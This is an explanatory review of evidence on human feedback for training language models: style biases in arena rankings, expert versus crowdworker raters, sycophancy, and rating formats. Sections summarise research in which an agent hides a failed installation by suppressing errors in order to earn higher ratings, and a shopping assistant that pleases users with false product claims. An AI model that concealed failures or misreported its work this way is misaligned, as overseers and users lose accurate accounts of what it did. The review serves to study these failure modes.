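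Later work separates justified from unjustified agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analysed three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that preference data was not consistently more sycophantic than the example answers that models learn to imitate before preference training. Raters' choices can still favour sycophancy on some topics, but these results make it unlikely that models learn a general habit of flattery from human preference data.

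### How chatbot arenas adjust for style

Public arenas need to separate style from substance because developers compete for places in their rankings. The research group LMSYS started Arena under the name Chatbot Arena, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the adjustment, called style control. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength β and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict votes from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds further terms:

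P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z measures how far the two answers differ in one feature (length, headers, bold text or lists). Each γ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature, and the regression estimates these weights together with the models' strengths. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values to get a relative difference. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. LMSYS then normalises these values.

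Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalised unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an equally strong rival's would win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, so most of voters' apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

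The adjustment moved some models a long way in the overall ranking:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational, so the last column may not rank models by substance alone. The regression estimates the weight on length largely by comparing votes on the same two models, checking whether A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long. A's longer answers may also be the ones that explain its reasoning step by step, in which case the weight includes some real merit. If voters reward both padding and useful detail, the uncorrected ranking places wordy models too high, and the corrected one places them too low. LMSYS proposed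 randomised trials to separate the two effects.

Someone also has to decide which features count as style. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and emotional tone to the list, using a language model to classify the tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to make fun of them. Subtracting the effect of tone in those cases would penalise models for following the request.

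The right correction for style also varies by task. In August 2025 Arena stopped using style control by default in its search model rankings, because style affected votes differently there. Voters' tastes seem steadier in ordinary chat, where LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports fairly stable style weights over time.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and promoted a high score on Arena, then called LMArena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the version of Llama 4 Maverick behind the score ranked second. Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" rather than the model that people could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, whose answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the standard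 version, which ranked 32nd.

According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions of models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference.

The dispute showed how far a developer can raise a ranking by tuning a model for voters, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the gain came from style. With style control on, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth. The rest of the gap to the other version, in 32nd place, could come from features that the control did not cover, such as tone and emoji, or from real differences in substance. The gap of thirty places was also smaller than it sounds, because the scores of neighbouring models often differed only marginally, according to The Decoder.

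Arena now requires a developer to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one it will publish, and removes the model from the ranking if it differs. This prevents a repeat of the Llama 4 case but does not stop developers from tuning for voters. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any developer may submit as many public and private variants as the site has capacity to test. A developer can therefore try several styles and publish the one voters like best.

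### When raters resist style

Raters do not always reward length. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, people usually preferred an improved summary even when the improvement made it shorter, and in the HelpSteer2 dataset verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness. Both projects gave raters detailed instructions, which may have made them less willing to accept padding. A correlation near zero could also occur if ratings rise with length at first and then fall, as they do in Hosking and colleagues' data.

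Experts may also be less swayed by length. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected over 20,000 votes from researchers on answers to questions about the scientific literature. The length coefficient was 0.141, less than half the overall figure in Search Arena, although the two sites also differ in their models and questions. Zhao and colleagues told the models to write plain text and used another language model to make the format consistent before anyone voted, so there was little difference in formatting left to correct for afterwards.

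Miroyan and colleagues found that voters' preference for an answer was associated almost as strongly with irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) as with citations that supported the claim beside them (0.285). The result is only a correlation, and a language model decided which citations were relevant, in a sample of about 800 conversations. But it suggests that many voters count citations without opening them.

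The judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) were more discriminating. They preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations, and they marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. The difference may be that a reader can see a missing reference on the page but has to open and read a source to learn that it is irrelevant. Length still shifted the win rate by 21.4%, while the study's measure of differences in content had no significant effect.

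## Do highly rated answers turn out to be correct and useful?

Someone may give a high rating to clear but wrong instructions for removing bicycle pedals, then jam a pedal when following them. Raters usually judge an answer before they could discover such a mistake. To check whether high ratings go to good answers, researchers compare the ratings with independent evidence, such as specialists' judgments, a test with a known result, or what happens to people who act on the answer.

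### Crowdworkers and professional translators

Machine translation researchers can compare crowdworkers with professional translators fairly directly, by showing both groups the same text. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) did this with leading entries from the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems. It used 1,418 segments (roughly sentences) of English news translated into German and 2,000 segments of Chinese news translated into English. Each segment had ten translations, two or three of them by people.

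Three professional translators marked the errors in each translation, up to five per segment. A major error, such as a serious mistranslation, added 5 points, most minor errors added 1, and a segment too garbled to analyse scored 25. A translation with one major mistranslation and two slightly awkward phrases would score 7, and lower scores are better.

Freitag and colleagues also collected ratings on a simple scale from 0 to 6, both from crowdworkers and from a separate group of professionals. This let them distinguish the effect of expertise from the effect of the method. Some of the Chinese–English translations ranked as follows, out of nine in the original competition and out of ten in the other columns:

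| Translation | Competition crowdworkers | Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The competition's crowdworkers ranked a human translation last. Professionals ranked both human translations first with either method. The human translations had error scores of 3.4 and 3.6 points per segment, well below the best machine's 5.0. Counting only accuracy errors gave almost the same ranking as counting all errors.

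Professionals who gave only a single number ranked the systems almost exactly as the error annotators did, so expertise mattered more here than how detailed the judgments were. The two methods agreed much less on single segments, with a correlation of about 0.5. This matters for reward models because they learn from individual ratings, whereas a ranking of systems averages thousands of them.

Using the 0–6 scale, crowdworkers put 41 of the 45 possible pairs of English–German translations in the same order as the professionals' error scores, but only 27 of 45 for Chinese–English, where guessing would give about 22. Freitag and colleagues found that Chinese–English was the harder task. Machine translations had about twice as many error points per segment as in English–German, and human translations had four times as many.

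One of the German translations was a paraphrase in which linguists had changed as many words and sentence structures as they could. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, and crowdworkers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues take this as evidence that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

The original competition's results are harder to interpret. It ranked the paraphrase last, but its raters for German were researchers and translators, not crowdworkers, so a lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation. They rated only part of the material, and the documents differed between systems. For Chinese, the crowdworkers compared each translation with a human reference instead of the original, so a good translation in different words could look wrong. The professional ratings used as the standard are also human judgments, and individual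 translators' error totals differed from the average by up to about 20% for German and 30% for Chinese.

Crowdworkers may have been adequate judges of older translation systems. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting their use tested weaker systems, and that the findings may not carry over to better ones. Anyone can recognize a garbled sentence, but noticing that a fluent translation has the wrong meaning requires knowing both languages.

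### Specialists and long answers

To judge whether an explanation of why people go bald is correct, a rater has to know the subject or look it up. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired specialists in seven fields, including biology and law, to compare pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. The specialists spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice.

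Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowdworkers had written about a different model, WebGPT. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. One specialist, for example, rejected an answer about blood clots because it wrongly said that blood thinners break up clots, an error that a reader without medical knowledge would have had no reason to suspect. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for specialists and 6 times for crowdworkers.

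The specialists and crowdworkers judged different questions and different models, and the specialists' explanations were about three times as long, which left more room for reasons of every kind. But length can't explain why crowdworkers, who wrote less, were far more likely to base their choice on conciseness or specific detail. Both groups gave ease of understanding as a deciding reason equally often, and more often than any other reason.

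Agreement between specialists ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues think the specialists disagreed because they weighed the qualities of an answer differently. Expertise helps a rater find a false claim, but experts can still disagree about how much that claim should count against an answer that is otherwise more complete.

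### Programmers with the means to check

Programmers can run the code in an answer, so they should catch mistakes more easily. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, 517 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. They found errors in 52% of the answers. That rate no longer describes current models, but they also tested how well people notice such errors.

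Twelve programmers, mostly students, compared unlabelled answers from ChatGPT and from people on the forum. They could run the code and read documentation, and had 20 minutes for up to eight questions. They rated the human answers as more correct, with an average of 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2 for ChatGPT's, and preferred them 65% of the time. Their ratings therefore reflected accuracy to some extent, but the programmers failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time.

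The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer in the other 35% of comparisons, and 77% of those answers were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, and the 77% is based on only about twenty choices, so it is less damning than it sounds. But it doesn't suggest that the programmers were picking out the cases where ChatGPT was right.

Ten of the twelve programmers said correctness was a main reason for their preferences. When Kabir and colleagues asked why they had missed errors, seven pointed to explanations that seemed logical, thorough and easy to read. Programmers who knew the topic well did not do significantly better, though with so few people, only a large difference would have been detectable.

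Running the code can also miss wrong answers. ChatGPT had misunderstood the question in 54% of the wrong answers, and code that solves the wrong problem may still run without an error. A rater needs a way to test whether the code does what the user wanted, and enough time to use it.

All three comparisons used systems from 2020 to 2023. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, but if the translation results are a guide, the remaining errors are harder to notice, which makes specialist raters more necessary. HelpSteer3-Preference recruited specialists. Another option is to give raters help, such as written critiques of the answers.

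### When the rater cannot see what happened

Even a specialist can't judge work they can't see. For example, an AI agent that runs commands on a computer may show the user only a log of the results. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what RLHF does in such cases.

In the main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, software that lets programs use the graphics card for calculations. After installing the driver, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try with an extra instruction that suppresses error messages. Installing the driver is worth 1 point to the user, and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts one more.

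When a log mentions only the driver, either the agent stopped, which is worth 1, or it hid a failure, which is worth 1 − 6 = −5. A rater who considers these equally likely will value the log at the average, −2.

| After the driver was installed | Log about CUDA | True value | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | success | 11 | 11 |
| Agent stopped | nothing | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | nothing | −5 | −2 |
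| CUDA failed, error shown | error | −4 | −4 |

The hidden failure is the worst of the four outcomes, but it gets the same rating as no attempt and a better rating than a reported failure.

Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. An agent that shows its errors scores 11 when the installation works and −4 when it fails, an average of 3.5, and the rater's estimate is also 3.5. An agent that hides its errors scores 11 or −5, an average of 3, but the rater's estimate is 4.5, so training on these ratings favours hiding errors. The ratings would favour showing errors only if the rater thought a hidden failure was more than five times as likely as the agent having simply stopped.

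Raters who suspect hidden failures can also reward the wrong behaviour. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the driver and collect 1 point. But a rater who is 90% sure that the silent log this leaves means a hidden failure would value it at −4.4. Attempting the installation openly is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater can see this. The ratings therefore favour a pointless attempt, because a visible failure removes the suspicion of a hidden one.

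Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation, where the agent gets better ratings by making its work look better than it is. They call the second overjustification, where the agent does worse work to avoid looking worse than it is. They prove that when events fully determine the log, a suboptimal policy that gets better ratings than an optimal one must show at least one of these problems.

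One remedy is to account for what the rater could see. In simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the training process the rater's exact beliefs, which produced the best policy in three of four cases. It failed in the case above, where the agent hides errors, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Ratings therefore can't show which kind of success the user prefers.

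The raters in this work are mathematical models with consistent beliefs, and the agents choose between only a few actions, so the proof shows that ratings can reward concealment but not how often this happens in real training. As evidence from real systems, Lang and colleagues cite studies such as Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF made errors harder for people to spot.

### Do people work faster with the assistants they prefer?

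A coding assistant's usefulness is easier to measure than that of most chatbots, because researchers can time the people who use it. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. Some had no assistant, some had one that suggested code as they typed, and some had one they could chat with. The researchers recorded how often programmers accepted suggestions or copied code from chat replies, and asked them at the end how helpful the assistant had been.

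| Model | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Time per task, compared with no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 29% | 4.2 | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 27% | 3.3 | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | 5.1 | 78 seconds shorter |

Programmers liked CodeLlama-34b least by every measure, but they worked faster with it than with the smaller CodeLlama model. Among those who used chat, the difference in speed was 22.8% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). Programmers without an assistant took 400 seconds per task on average.

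Their comments suggest why. CodeLlama-34b took about ten seconds to reply in chat, twice as long as the others, and its inline suggestions often had little to do with the surrounding code. These faults are irritating and easy to notice, but ignoring a bad suggestion takes only a moment, so they may have had little effect on how long tasks took.

The mismatch is limited, since the programmers' preferences did identify the best of the three models, GPT-3.5, which came first on every measure in the table. It was the only model that saved people a statistically significant amount of time compared with having no assistant, and no model significantly changed the number of tasks they completed. Mozannar and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in chat, where it got the highest helpfulness rating, 6.9, but did not make people significantly faster than GPT-3.5 did. The study covered few models, with only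 25 to 35 people using each version, so it can show that preference and speed sometimes diverge but not how closely they are related in general.

Mozannar and colleagues got a better measure by checking whether accepted suggestions were still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b stayed in more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the differences in speed. Acceptance alone reflects a first impression, because programmers often accept a suggestion just to look at it properly and then delete it.

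### Advice that people like

The benefit of personal advice is harder to measure, and the person rating it is often the one whose behaviour is in question. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four situations in which Reddit users had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed the person's actions or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical. Each participant saw only one kind of response.

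Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic responses about 9 to 15% higher. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. But they became more convinced that they were in the right. They were also less willing to apologise, take steps to improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and by 10% in the real ones. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received critical responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

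The experiments measured intentions and letters, but did not follow what participants later did. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so they compared only endorsement with disapproval. Without a neutral condition, the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people less willing to apologise and how much from criticism making them more willing.

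An apology isn't always the right outcome. In the imagined situations, outsiders had judged who was at fault, but in the real conflicts some participants may have had good reason to think they were in the right. The evidence that people gave high ratings to worse advice is therefore strongest in the first two experiments, which used imagined situations with no real stakes.

Raters in preference datasets show little general tendency to favor sycophantic answers, perhaps because hired raters have no personal stake in someone else's quarrel. Training on users' own ratings of personal advice may therefore be riskier than training on ratings from people who are not involved.

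In the second experiment, participants rated a response lower when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it affected their judgment of the conflict just as much.

### Asking for the rating later

If the problem is that raters judge too early, developers could wait to collect ratings until the outcome is known. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea with a shopping assistant. The user needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but only the assistant knows the features of the three products available.

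Liang and colleagues measured the true value of a conversation by what the user did next. The value is 0 if the user buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product without the required feature. If they buy a suitable product, the value is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so spending $1,000 when $800 would have been enough gives 0.8.

An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the assistant's answer influences that expectation. If a user wants a television with 8K resolution and none of those on sale has it, an assistant can please the user by claiming that one does. Hindsight feedback removes this advantage because the rater judges the conversation after seeing whether the purchase met the user's needs.

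Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A language model played the user, chose a product, learned how it turned out, and compared two conversations. The researchers argue that the simulated outcomes need not be perfectly accurate, as long as the assistant's answer can't influence them. In one run that trained a model on immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction rose steadily while true value fell below zero.

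They then tested two trained assistants on 200 people, half of whom used each one:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People's ratings before they learned the outcome barely indicated which assistant was better. A company that compared the two by customer satisfaction at the end of the chat might well have chosen the one that most people later regretted using.

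The human part of the study is good evidence that people can't rate what they can't check. It is weaker evidence about RLHF as developers practise it, because a language model supplied all the training feedback, and human raters might have taught the assistant to behave differently. The setting also suited the method unusually well, because a buyer quickly finds out whether a television has 8K resolution, whereas the effects of medical or career advice may take years to appear and depend on much besides the advice.

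### How much an immediate rating predicts, by task

An immediate rating is most reliable when the rater has all the information needed to judge the answer. A reader can tell directly whether an answer is easy to follow, has the right tone, and keeps to the requested length. This is partly true of summaries too, since a rater who has the original can check the summary against it if the instructions and time allow.

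Non-specialists can tell good translations, factual answers and code from clearly bad ones, but their ratings become unreliable when all the answers are fluent and the errors are subtle. Specialists are better at rating these tasks. Tests and completion times can replace part of the human judgment of code, if they measure what the user wanted.

Ratings are least reliable when the rater cannot see the work an agent did, or when the benefit depends on what the user does next, as with shopping and personal advice. In these cases, the worse answer can get a high rating. Asking a more careful or more expert rater the same question at the same moment may not help, because the missing information is in a hidden log or depends on events that have not happened yet.

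How well ratings track usefulness also depends on the model being rated. In the shopping study, Liang and colleagues found that users' immediate ratings correlated with the true value of their purchases for the assistant trained on hindsight feedback, but found no significant correlation for the one trained on immediate feedback. Users had the same task and the same limited information in both cases. When the assistant was mostly truthful, satisfied users had usually bought the right thing.

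## How much does a judgment depend on the way it is asked for?

In the shopping study, people changed their ratings once they knew how their purchases had turned out. Ratings can also change when the developer asks for them differently, even if the answer and its consequences stay the same. Elicitation is the way a developer asks for a judgment: the question, scale, instructions and interface.

Of the two answers about bicycle pedals, one is accurate but rambling, and the other is clear but wrong about the left pedal. A developer can ask raters to score each answer from 1 to 7, or ask which is better. A comparison may or may not allow a tie, and it may ask how much better the winner is. The question can cover overall quality or only accuracy, and the instructions can tell raters to check the directions or let them decide whether to. The developer also has to put one of the answers first.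 These choices can greatly affect the judgment. A rater who sees only the clear answer might give it a 6, but a rater who sees both will notice that they disagree about the left pedal and so have a reason to look it up.

### Scores and choices

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether scores and choices lead to the same result. They used answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the same answers in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers then turned the scores into choices, so that a 5 against a 4 counted as a win and two 5s as a tie. The results for 500 pairs, combining three people's judgments under each method, were:

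| | Choice: tie | Choice: answer 1 | Choice: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scores: answer 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Scores: answer 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods agreed on 40.6% of pairs, the sum of the diagonal, and disagreed on 59.4%. (The paper's text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but its tables have these the other way round.)

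Most of the disagreements are mild. In 45% of all pairs, or about three quarters of the disagreements, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. Someone who thinks one answer is slightly better may well give both a 5. The methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, which is about a third of the 41.5% in which both gave a winner. Guessing would produce opposite winners in half of those.

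Some of this is disagreement between people, since different crowdworkers did the scoring and the choosing. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's choices matched the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the table above gives 63.1%, so agreement across the two methods was about the same as agreement within one. But the table compares two groups of three, which should agree more than one person and a group of three, because combining judgments removes some noise. The format therefore probably has some effect, but much of the 59.4% could come from ties and ordinary disagreement.

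In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people and set a long list of rules, and both answers broke several of them. People who scored the answers separately gave the first 4, 4 and 5 and the second 2, 1 and 2, mostly because of the broken rules. But two of the three people who compared the answers chose the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". This suggests that people may check an answer against the request when they score it alone, but pay more attention to how the answers differ when they compare two.

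Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, removed the difference between raters by having the same people use both methods. The 33 raters, students on a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs of answers from the dataset of Bai and colleagues. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better answer in each pair. Their choices matched the order of their scores 60% of the time, or 88% if a tie counts as compatible with either choice. In the other 12% of cases, they chose the answer they scored lower, a rate close to the 14.2% in the other study.

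Two students who compared the same pair agreed 59% of the time, so changing the format altered about as many results as changing the person. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. But the students never did the same task twice in the same format, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency between sessions.

The study found no evidence that comparisons are more reliable than scores. Agreement between students, corrected for chance, was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues had given up on scores because people could not make fine distinctions consistently, but a five-point scale requires only coarse ones.

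### Testing a model with the question that trained it

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether the feedback format affects the finished system. They trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People then compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 553 new instructions.

When people judged by choosing, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the reward model trained on scores and to 45.1% with the one trained on choices. When they judged by scoring, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points respectively, a difference too small to mean much with 553 instructions. With GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different type of reward model, the model trained on the format used for judging did better. The model trained on scores led 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 gave scores, and trailed 43.9% to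 47.3% when it made choices.

GPT-3.5 also supplied all the training feedback, because there was too little human data. The experiment therefore can't show that people's scores and choices would train different models. It is better evidence that a developer who trains and evaluates a model with the same kind of question may overestimate how much it has improved.

### Ties and strength of preference

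Bansal and colleagues discarded ties before training a reward model on choices, because the standard training loss requires a winner and a loser. Converting GPT-3.5's scores into choices would have produced ties in 57.4% of pairs, so they trained their other reward model to predict the scores directly.

A developer can avoid losing data by not allowing ties, but then raters have to pick a winner even when they see almost no difference, and the loss treats that choice like a clear win. Such cases were common in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, where students saw no difference in 20% of their comparisons, a small one in 44% and a large one in 36%.

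Stiennon and colleagues asked raters how confident they were, on a 9-point scale, that one summary was better. The researchers found that low-confidence choices helped the reward model less than confident ones but were still worth including. They used the confidence scores mainly to choose data for testing reward models. For each rater, they estimated the confidence level above which that person's choices would match the researchers' about 80% of the time, and kept only choices above it.

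### What raters read, and in what order

Arena's voters favoured the answer on the left in one of the site's formats, but position doesn't always matter. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, randomised the positions of the answers for 300 crowdworkers and found no preference for either side.

One study found that people often decide before they finish reading. Its interface blurred all the text except the part under the mouse cursor, to record which words people read. People skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially in the answer they went on to reject. They went back to text they had already read in 54% of trials, and 74% of the people who did so finished on the answer they chose, perhaps to confirm their decision. Reading through a small window is slow and may have made people give up sooner than usual. But if raters skip endings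 in ordinary interfaces too, an error in the last paragraph will lower a rating less than the same error in the first.

Stiennon and colleagues used reading order to improve raters' judgments of summaries. They had raters write down what they took each summary to mean before reading the original post. This put raters in the same position as the summary's intended readers, because someone who has already read the post can fill in, without noticing, whatever a vague summary leaves out.

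### How instructions and supervision changed what was rewarded

The early summarisation projects show how much can depend on what researchers tell their raters. Ziegler and colleagues gave raters written instructions and about 100 worked examples, and told them to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarising news articles.

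Under those instructions, copying was a good strategy. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each source and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. For a model trained to imitate human summaries, the counts were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often mixed up names.

The gap in the instructions explains why training did not discourage copying, but not why raters preferred the copied summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. They also preferred the first three sentences of a post to a human-written summary 97% of the time. Some raters may have taken copying as a sign of accuracy, and Ziegler and colleagues may have failed to catch this because judgments arrived continuously during training. By the time they identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from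 that rater's judgments.

Stiennon and colleagues collected judgments in batches instead, and supervised the raters closely. New raters did paid practice comparisons, and for some of these they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. The researchers also answered raters' questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with them by video call. They paid by the hour rather than per comparison, which removed one reason to rush.

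The written instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. They included no fixed rule for trading one off against another. Raters were expected to learn this through practice and feedback, so much of the standard came from contact with the researchers. The rules for separate accuracy scores were stricter. A summary with any statement that was not in the post, however minor, could score at most 5 out of 7. For news articles, the researchers told raters to care less about flowing sentences, because the human-written summaries had started out as bullet points.

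Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their raters on the best of four Reddit summaries only 46% of the time, compared with about 60% among themselves. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their raters more closely. On one set of comparisons, they agreed with their raters 77% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (73%). The closer supervision appears to have removed the gap. However, they had selected and trained the raters to agree with them, so the agreement shows that the raters learned the researchers' standard but doesn't show that the standard was right.

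Supervision can't fully explain the better summaries either, because Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models and started reinforcement learning from a model that already imitated human summaries. When Ziegler and colleagues tried that starting point with their original instructions, copying fell to 6% for Reddit posts and 30% for news. The new starting point alone might therefore have removed most of the copying. But it would not have corrected the raters' judgments, since they still preferred the summaries from the model that copied more.

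Raters' standards can also drift during a long project. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare the imitation-trained model's summaries with human-written ones in most batches, and found that the win rate stayed roughly constant. In OpenAI's later *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often reviewed the first one's work in detail, and the first could reply.

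### The same answer, scored again

Better instructions help only if raters have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often don't. They draw on survey research, including the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people often gave unrelated answers to the same political questions at different times. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such responses non-attitudes. Psychologists later found that people also construct preferences on the spot from whatever seems relevant at the time, so someone may choose A over B but give B the higher score when asked to rate them.

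To look for this in data on chatbots, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored models' answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four types:

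| Type | What lies behind the score | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | A routine greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
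| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

The researchers selected the cases in the table for being inconsistent, so the table does not show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The paper reports that 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM had scores at least 15 points apart, but the person had scored the same answer both times in only 65 of those. It doesn't report how many identical answers got consistent scores, so the true rate of inconsistency is unknown.

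The sorting involved a lot of interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues classed the greeting as a non-attitude because they could not think of any preference that would explain such different scores. But the person may have used the scale differently each time, giving 100 because nothing was wrong with the greeting and 50 because nothing was special about it. They might still reliably prefer it to a rude reply. Asking for a comparison avoids this problem, so the PRISM cases are stronger evidence against absolute scores than against the choices that most reward models learn from. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

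### The same request in different words

In PluriHarms, the other dataset in the study, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that made what they considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

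| Pair of prompts | Average harm rating, version 1 | Average harm rating, version 2 | People more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs executives' education | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
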